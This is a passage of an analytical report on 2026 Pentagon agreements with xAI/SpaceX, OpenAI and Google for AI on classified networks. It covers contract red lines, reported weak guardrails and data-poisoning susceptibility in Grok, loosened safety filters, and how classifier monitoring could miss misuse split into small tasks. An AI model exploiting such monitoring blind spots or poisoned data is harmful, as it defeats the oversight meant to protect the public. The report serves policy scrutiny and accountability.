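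If the report is right, it counts heavily against the idea that officials feared sabotage. An agency that believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would be unlikely to choose that software to protect its networks. The report fits much better with a dispute over contract terms, in which the department still wanted Anthropic's best technology. Jain reported in May that Michael had called Mythos a "national security moment".

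In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had plenty of other vendors, but Claude was then the only frontier model in wide use on classified networks. The May announcement of agreements with eight other companies made his threat far more credible. Officials may have hoped that it would push Anthropic to accept their terms, and the release's closing line about developers that allow "full and effective use" of their models would suit that purpose. But the department was also preparing seriously to do without Anthropic, defending the designation in court and spending months moving its staff to other models.

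## SpaceX and the Grok agreement

While Anthropic was refusing the department's terms, Elon Musk's AI company xAI accepted them. In mid-February 2026, a senior administration official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three competitors was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. On February 23, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. xAI was the first developer to accept the lawful-use clause for classified work, a few days before OpenAI reached a deal.

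### The February agreement

Neither side has published the February agreement, so the public knows of its terms only through unnamed officials. It probably settled the terms of a deal that had been in preparation for at least two months. On December 22, 2025, xAI promised the military "government-optimized foundation models to support classified operational workloads" in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), without mentioning any conditions on their use. On January 12, 2026, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in South Texas that leading models would "very soon" be on every classified network, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

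The confirmation came the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, so Hegseth could point to a developer that had already accepted the department's terms. But defense officials conceded to Axios that removing and replacing Claude would be very difficult. Officials also considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, and OpenAI's and Google's models equal to Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*.

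Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS who once worked on the department's AI strategy, said of Grok and Claude, "I do not believe they are peers in performance right now" (The Wall Street Journal, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*, 2026).

### Why the list names SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX therefore already owned xAI when the Grok agreement became public, although officials and reporters still used the name xAI. By May, the department was using the name SpaceX. Musk controlled both companies before the merger, so Grok remained under his control.

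Some reports now call the business SpaceXAI, while the Department of War launched the unclassified version in August as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". The department had signed its contract with Starshield AI more than a year earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026). That timing fits the July 2025 award to xAI, so Starshield AI is probably a newer name for the part of xAI that sells to the government.

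The merger changes the bargaining position of both sides. US government agencies accounted for a fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). With almost $4 billion a year at stake, SpaceX has a good reason not to quarrel with the government over one chatbot. But the department also needs SpaceX's rockets and satellites, so it would find it much harder to exclude SpaceX than Anthropic if the two disagreed over Grok.

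### Whether the agreement covers more than Grok

The May release lists SpaceX without naming a product, but the evidence suggests that the agreement covers only Grok. The department introduced all eight companies as AI companies, and Emil Michael did not include SpaceX in his examples of infrastructure companies. The agreement could still in principle include satellite links or computing power.

SpaceX's satellite work has its own contracts. *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026) mentions one of them separately from the May deal, a Space Force agreement worth up to $4.16 billion to develop satellites that track moving aircraft. SpaceX also uses the Starshield name for its military satellites, but a shared brand is poor evidence that the satellite work and the May deal are a package.

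According to a Wall Street Journal report that Edwards summarizes, SpaceX and the department were still negotiating in July over data center capacity for running AI models, in a deal that could be worth billions of dollars and could still fall through. Neither side answered questions from Rooprai of Reuters. The talks are the best evidence that the May agreement did not cover computing, since there should have been less left to discuss if it had. That is only an inference, because the agreement may have been a framework that left prices and quantities for later.

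SpaceX also rents computing power to two other companies on the May list, which makes the department's eight suppliers less independent of one another than they look. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

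The leases probably have little effect on models already running on classified networks, because those models run in separate, government-approved data centers. Reflection faces more risk over the longer term, since a startup that lost its main source of chips would struggle to build new models.

### What the contract papers contain

The xAI documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit cover the July 2025 prototype award and its later amendments. Like the other three companies' documents, they describe a joint plan to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". None of the xAI documents has a section on system oversight, though an OpenAI document dated February 27 has one that the government blacked out completely.

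The available documents do not yet establish that OpenAI kept some supervision and xAI gave it up. The OpenAI document covers classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent xAI document. The heading "System Oversight" does not specify who oversees whom.

It is not known whether xAI's February terms changed in May, but there are some reasons to think they might have. Officials described the February standard as "all lawful use", while the wording in the May release is "lawful operational use". After reaching its own deal, OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. If the department did so and xAI accepted, Grok would now come with limits it did not have in February. Anonymous sources told the New York Times that at least some companies had obtained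 safeguards, but did not name the companies.

The terms probably stayed the same. Bloomberg counted SpaceX's agreement among those that added to earlier deals, and xAI had shown no public interest in restrictions. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth how the language xAI agreed to in February differed from the May language, and requested an answer by July 20. The contract would show whether the terms changed, as well as the price and the version of Grok the department bought. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that in May officials had not said which models would run on the classified networks first.

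### The drone software contest

xAI was also the only frontier developer to bid in full in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, Axios reported in February. OpenAI made a limited bid, to translate voice commands into digital instructions, and left out drone control, weapon integration and target selection.

The contest is separate from the agreement on classified networks. Axios did not describe xAI's proposal or say whether it relied on Grok, and bidding does not mean xAI won a contract. Still, the bid is better evidence of xAI's attitude than the lawful-use clause, which a company might sign expecting its model to do little more than summarize reports. In the bid, xAI offered to work on drone software, which is close to one of Anthropic's red lines.

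How close depends on details that are not public, because an autonomous drone may be unarmed or need a person's approval to fire. There is also a serious case for such software. Axios gave the example of an AI system that could take down a swarm of dangerous drones almost instantly, faster than people could, but with a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how small it is. Amodei's objection about Claude's reliability applies at least as strongly to a model that officials considered less reliable.

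### Warnings about Grok's safeguards

Several government offices had raised concerns about Grok before xAI's agreement became public. The Wall Street Journal described four sets of warnings, mostly citing people familiar with them.

| Office | When | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | November 2024 | Grok had particular security problems that other models, including Claude, did not |
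| The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) | Biden administration | Training data was hard to trace, guardrails were weak, and xAI did too little to attack its own model in search of flaws |
| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Before February 2026 | Memos questioned Grok's safety and whether it met government ethics standards |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Early 2026 | Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" |

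Matthew Johnson, who led the responsible AI team, left in February. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the department's push to expand AI. Johnson only pointed the newspaper to a post praising his staff.

These warnings are not equally strong. The NSA's review was 15 months old by then, and xAI has released newer models since. The GSA's finding is more recent but concerns Grok in "unguarded configurations", which presumably means without extra filters. Those configurations may be more relevant to military use than filtered ones, because xAI had reportedly lifted its ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems.

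People who had reviewed Grok for the government also found it more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model learns from. A foreign intelligence service could use this to distort the model's answers without breaking into a network. xAI's December announcement raises a related worry because it promised government users real-time information from X, Musk's social network, where anyone can post. A closed network would block a live feed but would not remove what the model had already learned in training.

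On March 15, Warren (2026) sent Hegseth ten questions about Grok, including whether the department had tested it the way it tests other purchases. She listed Grok's public failures, including antisemitic posts and advice on committing murder. She also cited an estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, and noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok chats had turned up on Google.

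Some of these failures have little bearing on a closed military network, where Google can't index anyone's chats. They are better evidence of how carefully xAI checks a product before releasing it, which matters on any network. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further than Warren. With more than 30 other organizations, it urged the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies, according to its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

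In response, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told The Wall Street Journal that the department was "excited" to have "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies onboard". The GSA said it evaluates all models rigorously and was keeping Grok on schedule. Musk and xAI did not respond.

The only substantive defense of Grok is second-hand, from Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of press reports. According to the summary, GSA administrator Ed Forst took his concerns to the White House, and chief of staff Susie Wiles then called xAI. The company replied that it had a separate platform for government and that safety fixes were under way. A separate platform could well be safer than the public chatbot, but only test results would show that.

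Officials did find Grok good at one task, imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. The trait the GSA complained about may help here, since a model that refuses few requests can play a ruthless opponent more convincingly.

### How much the government uses Grok

In March, the Pentagon described Grok as "onboarded but not yet being used", according to Claw Times. By September, Grok was in use on Maven.

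Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found little use of Grok in the federal government. Federal records for 2025 list more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier, of which three involved Grok, 26 Claude, 33 Google's products and 234 OpenAI's models. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI because agencies could buy Grok through the GSA only from September 2025, and the OpenAI figure includes Microsoft Copilot, which many offices get with their other Microsoft software. The records also exclude the Pentagon.

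Reuters' account of the Pentagon relied on one source with direct knowledge, who said many staff preferred other companies' tools. The source said staff at DARPA, the department's research agency, used Gemini for engineering analysis and Claude for coding, writing and research, but generally not Grok, which the source called "just not the best model out there". This account is mainly about researchers and dates from before the move off Claude was complete. Michael's later praise of Grok's speed doesn't contradict it, because the fastest model available may not be the most accurate.

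### Musk's influence

In September 2025, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration" in xAI's first Pentagon award. A former contracting official had said that the award "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. Musk had access to sensitive contracting data while working for the government earlier that year. This is a reason to look into the award, but there is no public evidence that he used the data to win it. The classified deal has a simpler explanation, since xAI was the first of the four developers to accept the department's terms.

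The conflict of interest has since become more direct. In October 2026, the Pentagon enlisted Musk to help decide which weapons to build next, while SpaceX held $8 billion in defense contracts, according to *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The appointment came too late to affect the May agreements, but Musk will now advise the department while it chooses between Grok and its competitors.

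## OpenAI's agreement and its published terms

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, four days after a defense official confirmed xAI's. It has since published several paragraphs of the contract, more than any other company on the May list. Some heavily redacted papers have also become public through a lawsuit.

That Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic. In the afternoon he told staff at a company meeting that a deal was emerging, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Within hours he announced on X that the Pentagon had agreed to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and to keep "human responsibility for the use of force".

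The department accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it had just cut off Anthropic over. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes at length a LinkedIn explanation by Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships. She described the department's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", so long as the company did not use its usage policies to govern military operations. OpenAI therefore accepted "all lawful uses", but had the department list in the contract the laws that bind it on surveillance and autonomy. By her account, the limits rest on existing law and on OpenAI's own technology.

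### The clauses of February 28

OpenAI published its three red lines the next day, along with what it called the relevant contract language. The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. It then sets restrictions that are narrower than the red lines.

| Red line as announced | Contract wording | Condition attached |
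|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information | "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and orders the contract lists |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" | Only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores | The system will not "assume other high-stakes decisions" | Only decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval |

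**Weapons.** The restriction on weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control. If no rule does, the department could let the model direct an autonomous weapon without breaching this clause. The main policy on the subject, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than control. An officer who approves a weapon in advance, knowing that it will pick its own targets, has arguably exercised judgment without controlling the strike. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that even Altman's looser phrase, "human responsibility", is close to existing policy and weaker than Anthropic's red line.

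As published, the clause adds little or nothing to what the department's own policy already forbids. But it gives OpenAI grounds, which no company would otherwise have, to complain if the department breaks that policy.

The contract's next sentence may offer stronger protection. It calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, and it cites the directive by date, January 25, 2023. Hegseth's strategy created a board that can waive the department's internal requirements. If the board waived this testing, OpenAI could argue that the contract still required it. The human-control clause cites no dated rule, so waiving the human-control requirement could also remove the prohibition that depends on it.

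**Surveillance.** Any handling of private information in intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, the department's directives and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence collection. Critics doubted that these rules exclude much. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that the government had collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one of the statutes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) also lists bulk programs under the executive order. OpenAI later excluded the National Security Agency (NSA), which ran these programs, but the programs show that officials have read the same authorities as allowing very large-scale surveillance.

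The word "unconstrained" drew similar objections. EFF, a digital rights group, asked what it means and who decides. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, called such wording "language that's designed to allow optionality for leadership". The remaining clause bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" other law and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, so it again adds no limits beyond existing law.

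### The backlash and the March 2 language

The rate of ChatGPT uninstalls quickly rose by nearly 300%, though that figure doesn't show how many people left, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and The Decoder reported that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

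On Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced two additions to the agreement. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the department must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

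The mention of commercial data is the most important change. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, explained that the first version covered only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers. Agencies can lawfully buy such data, and AI could turn it into detailed pictures of people's lives. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned that the result may be mass surveillance "in effect".

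Mulligan did not help OpenAI's case when someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercial data at scale and she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that the department itself takes a different view. A declassified 2022 intelligence report describes purchases of such data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant after its lawyers approved.

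The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, citing The Atlantic and the New York Times, reports that bulk data on Americans was also central to the final talks with Anthropic. If the March 2 clause means what most readers would assume, the department gave OpenAI a term it had refused Anthropic three days earlier. But the wording also allows a narrower reading, which the department may have adopted.

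Most of the department's leeway comes from the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that compliance could depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what it produces. If an analyst searches a huge dataset for foreign suspects and the model also returns profiles of Americans, the department could call those profiles incidental. Laperruque gave a real example of such a dataset. US Special Operations Command bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% were American, the military obtained sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone.

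It is also uncertain which activities count as surveillance. For years the government has maintained that the term covers only the collection of data, not later searches of it. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to compile dossiers on citizens from existing databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the legal point doesn't depend on his motives. The second addition to OpenAI's agreement partly addresses the problem. It covers the "use" of commercial data as well as its purchase, which suggests that searching counts, at least for data from brokers.

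The phrase "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition, though the department would find it awkward to argue later that it had never understood the limit that way. On balance, the March 2 language improves on the first version. It should stop an office from openly buying data to track particular Americans. It gives much less protection to Americans whose data is in a collection that officials bought for another purpose, and it gives foreigners none. According to a comment from the University of Oxford, Anthropic's terms did not protect foreigners from mass surveillance either.

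The additions did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work. She resigned on March 7 and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Neither of the published additions contains this assurance. Carson did not believe it was in the contract because, he reasoned, it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence analysis, including for the war with Iran.

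Even if the exclusion of these agencies is binding, it may not last. OpenAI's post says that serving them would take "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification" to the existing contract. The two sides had just shown with the March 2 additions that they could agree on a modification quickly. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but didn't name them.

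The limits of the excluded agencies' work are also hard to define. According to the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, Mulligan said that the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence gathering and covert action. Military operations generally come under Title 10. Nolan explains that the two overlap, and the Defense Intelligence Agency does work under both. Laperruque asked whether an intelligence agency could have another Pentagon office run a task for it, and what would happen in joint task forces.

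US Cyber Command falls just outside the exclusion. It had an active $3.5 million contract with OpenAI when the company announced the exclusion, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, sits on OpenAI's board. None of this breaks the promise, because Cyber Command is a military command and the contract is separate.

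Maven is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. By September, its users were working with ChatGPT, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, one of the department's intelligence agencies, had long had a technology chief for Maven. The agency's staff may not have access to ChatGPT in Maven, or OpenAI and the department may have changed the exclusion or may read it narrowly. Neither has said which explanation is correct.

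### Whether cloud-only hosting keeps the models out of weapons

OpenAI will run its models only in cloud data centers, not on "edge" devices (computers in or near equipment such as drones). The company argues that the contract could not permit a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on the device.

The restriction does exclude one important design, a drone that must keep fighting alone when an enemy jams its radio link. Such a drone needs its software on board, so it will not run OpenAI's software if the department honors the restriction.

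But a weapon can get its instructions from elsewhere. According to Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall*, which relays The Atlantic, Anthropic had turned down a similar arrangement from the Pentagon. Anthropic reasoned that battlefield drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centers, and that the military will want to connect them to the most powerful models. On this view, the difference between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". A source told The Verge, which Glover cites, that much of the "kill chain", such as identifying and tracking a target, already runs on large models in the cloud.

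A cloud model could thus choose a target and send its location to a drone that carries out the attack. The published contract doesn't clearly prohibit this, because its weapons clause is conditional. Cloud hosting makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but a cloud model could still be used in others. Cloud hosting doesn't hinder mass surveillance, which needs so much data that it would almost have to run in the cloud.

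### Who controls the safety stack

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models with "guardrails off". Tillipman thought this might be the most meaningful protection. A filter can stop a request before anyone acts on the answer, while a contract claim comes afterwards.

She also identified the main difficulty, which is that the published text does not settle whether the contract's promise of "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's discretion prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's strategy favors the promise, since it directs officials to avoid models with limits on lawful use.

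Altman told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon's Classified Networks*. At a later meeting, he said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the department wanted. If he is right, OpenAI's discretion lasts only as long as the department prefers the company's models to the alternatives. By September the department had Grok running alongside ChatGPT on Maven, which made switching easier.

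OpenAI's post contrasts its approach with that of other labs that "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work. But Axios had reported in February that OpenAI itself had lifted its ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems. The post and the report could both be true if OpenAI kept stricter controls for classified work, but the report makes OpenAI's claim to be more careful than other labs less convincing.

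### What OpenAI can detect on a classified network

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. These are smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and can flag or block them. This would be a large step, because Anthropic could not see any of the department's use of Claude on closed networks.

Classifiers can technically run inside a closed network, and cleared OpenAI employees could read their alerts there. But the department has to approve and install every change, so OpenAI's updates are probably slow. OpenAI has not published who receives the alerts, whether its staff may read the requests that triggered them, or what happens after an alert.

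Some violations would also be hard for any classifier to recognize. A classifier can easily flag a request to follow a named American, but a request to sort ten million location records by travel pattern may look the same whether the phones belong to Americans or foreigners. Software outside the model determines whether a list of coordinates goes to an officer or straight to a drone. Classifiers are therefore more likely to catch careless or blatant misuse than to catch a program that lawyers have approved and engineers have divided into small tasks.

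To address such gaps, OpenAI promises "cleared forward-deployed" engineers, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract amendment of February 27, which The Intercept obtained, provides for the engineers and allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. Their stated job is to help government staff set up and use the system, which is different from checking on those staff. The Intercept questioned how OpenAI's experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians.

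The natural place to look for the researchers' role would be the amendment's "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of it.

OpenAI's staff cannot overrule a commander, regardless of what they can see. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and said Hegseth would have the final word on how the Pentagon uses the technology.

### Old law and the right to leave

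OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. This would be valuable because a defense secretary can change department policy without Congress. But Jain found nothing in the first published text that would stop the policies from changing.

His reading fits the clauses well. Only the weapons directive has a date that fixes a version. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times. The contract may have a general clause that fixes the version of every law it cites, but OpenAI has not published one. Such a clause would also protect only against new wording. The government could still adopt a new secret interpretation of an old law, which is the danger Laperruque and Tillipman both stressed.

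OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, "as with any contract". But federal contracts differ from others because, as Tillipman explains, the ordinary procurement rules usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute and seek relief, mostly money, later.

OpenAI's contract seems to fall outside those rules. Tillipman could not tell in March what kind of contract it was, but the papers released since then treat the classified deployment as an amendment to OpenAI's prototype award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement record, dates that award to June 2025 and lists it as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of contract that the department uses for prototypes. The award now runs to June 2027. The normal law on contract disputes does not cover such agreements, so each side has only the exit rights it negotiated, and OpenAI's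 may be better or worse than an ordinary contractor's.

By the time OpenAI used those rights, the prohibited use would already have happened. Terminating could also harm OpenAI, because the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over terms. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it during the war. OpenAI's threat to terminate is believable mainly for a flagrant violation that it could prove, and the proof would probably be classified.

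Publishing the contract's unclassified text would settle several of these points. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation, then told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines have no force, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. It is at least as likely that both sides understand the contract the same way, and that the department accepted the limits because it does not believe it is planning anything they forbid. OpenAI supports this explanation when it says the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal.

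### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026, Biddle published parts of a contract document from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document, labeled P00003, expanded the 2025 prototype award. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined in the document as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 in a separate document that it and the government signed on February 6.

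The official account then changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

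OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, was firmer, saying the company had "never agreed" to such language and that the document looked like an early draft from the department. He said OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the department had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier version had contained it.

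OpenAI's explanation is possible, since a draft and a final version could both carry the label P00003, and the February 6 signatures could belong to the final one. But the lawsuit sought only final documents, none of the released papers is marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer initially vouched for this one. The evidence does not show that OpenAI accepted the phrase, but confirming the denials would require the correct document. The February 27 amendment doesn't settle the question, because it has the same "Mission Models" heading and the government redacted everything beneath it.

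Evans's explanation creates a different problem for OpenAI because it seems to conflict with what Mulligan wrote in March, that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". If the department drafted the phrase, it did at some point want a say in how often the models refuse. Mulligan may have meant only the final talks, but she left out an earlier request that OpenAI says it had to reject.

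It is less clear how bad a low refusal rate would be. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also have a milder meaning, because ordinary chatbots refuse work that is routine for a military. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes. A model that declined every such request would be useless to a targeting staff, and OpenAI could train it to answer them while still refusing to help with domestic surveillance. The released text calls for few refusals but doesn't list any that should remain.

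### Whether the May agreement changed anything

The Pentagon's May announcement probably did not change OpenAI's terms. On May 1, OpenAI told AP that its part of the announcement was the agreement it had already made public. The Washington Examiner's account that day was slightly different. It reported that the military already had OpenAI's tools for military scenarios and that the new agreement let their use "expand to everyday operations". OpenAI is the better source on its own contract, and the earlier wording, "all lawful purposes", would already have covered everyday work. The phrase "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's release is most likely a summary of the older terms.

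OpenAI still describes those terms as firm limits. Evans said in September that the signed agreement includes all three red lines, but did not mention the conditions in the published clauses. By late November, Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, was leading OpenAI's work on its military limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her experience should help her recognize when the department is stretching the terms, but it could also make her more willing to accept the department's reading of them.

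## Google's agreement and its employees' protest

Google signed its agreement for classified work at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, 2026, four days before the Pentagon's announcement, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Earlier that day, hundreds of Google employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. The agreement amends Google's $200 million prototype award from July 2025, under which the Pentagon was already using Gemini on unclassified systems such as GenAI.mil.

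### The terms as The Information reported them

Neither side has published the amendment. Its terms come from a report in The Information, a technology news site, and that report relied on a person familiar with the deal. Other outlets repeated parts of the wording, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) quotes the most.

| Subject | Reported term | Practical effect |
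|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "any lawful government purpose" | The department needs no approval from Google for a particular use |
| Red lines | The system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Both sides state an expectation |
| Military decisions | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions | Google cannot stop a lawful operation |
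| Safety stack | Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government requests it | The department can have a block loosened |

The first term has the best support. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), and a source described it as "all lawful use" in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The other three terms depend mostly on The Information's single source.

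The reported wording of the second term mentions surveillance and weapons but doesn't forbid either use. Some early coverage got this wrong. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described a deal with no exceptions for either use, while IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* described a contract that "bars" both.

### Why "should not" is hard to enforce

In a contract, "must not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" usually expresses only a hope or expectation. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought the wording put no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

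The no-veto clause removes most of the remaining force of the "should not" sentence. Unlawful uses are already outside "any lawful government purpose", so the sentence could matter only for lawful uses that Google opposes, such as profiling Americans with purchased data. Google has agreed that it has no veto over those uses. It could complain, but the department could answer that it had considered the sentence and decided to go ahead.

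The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" also weakens the sentence, because it comes at the end and can apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, a mass surveillance program would meet the expectation as long as an analyst supervised it.

The agreement's wording on weapons is better than its reputation. It expressly includes target selection, and it refers to human "control", where DoD Directive 3000.09 refers only to "judgment". If the wording were binding, it would have limited what Maven's users could do with Gemini. Because it is only a statement of intent, it mainly gives Google something to quote in a private complaint or at a congressional hearing.

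### What adjusting a filter involves

A filter is usually a classifier that scores each request or answer for some kind of content, such as instructions for making explosives, and blocks anything above a threshold. Engineers can raise the threshold, switch off a category or exempt certain users. They can also rewrite the standing instructions the model receives with every request. None of this changes the model itself, so the work is fairly quick, apart from getting the change approved and installed on a closed network.

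Refusals that a model learned in training are harder to remove, because changing them takes more training and produces a new version. Google's reported duty covers "settings and filters", which may not include retraining. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, read the duty more broadly, telling Nolan that Google has to remove safeguards within the models if they prevent the government from doing something lawful.

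The department has a good reason to want such a term. A filter designed for the public might block an ammunition officer's question about how far apart to store shells, and a supplier that refused to fix this would be selling a poor product. But the reported term doesn't list any filters that must stay on, and Google gave up control of a layer over which OpenAI claims "full discretion".

### Google's account of API access

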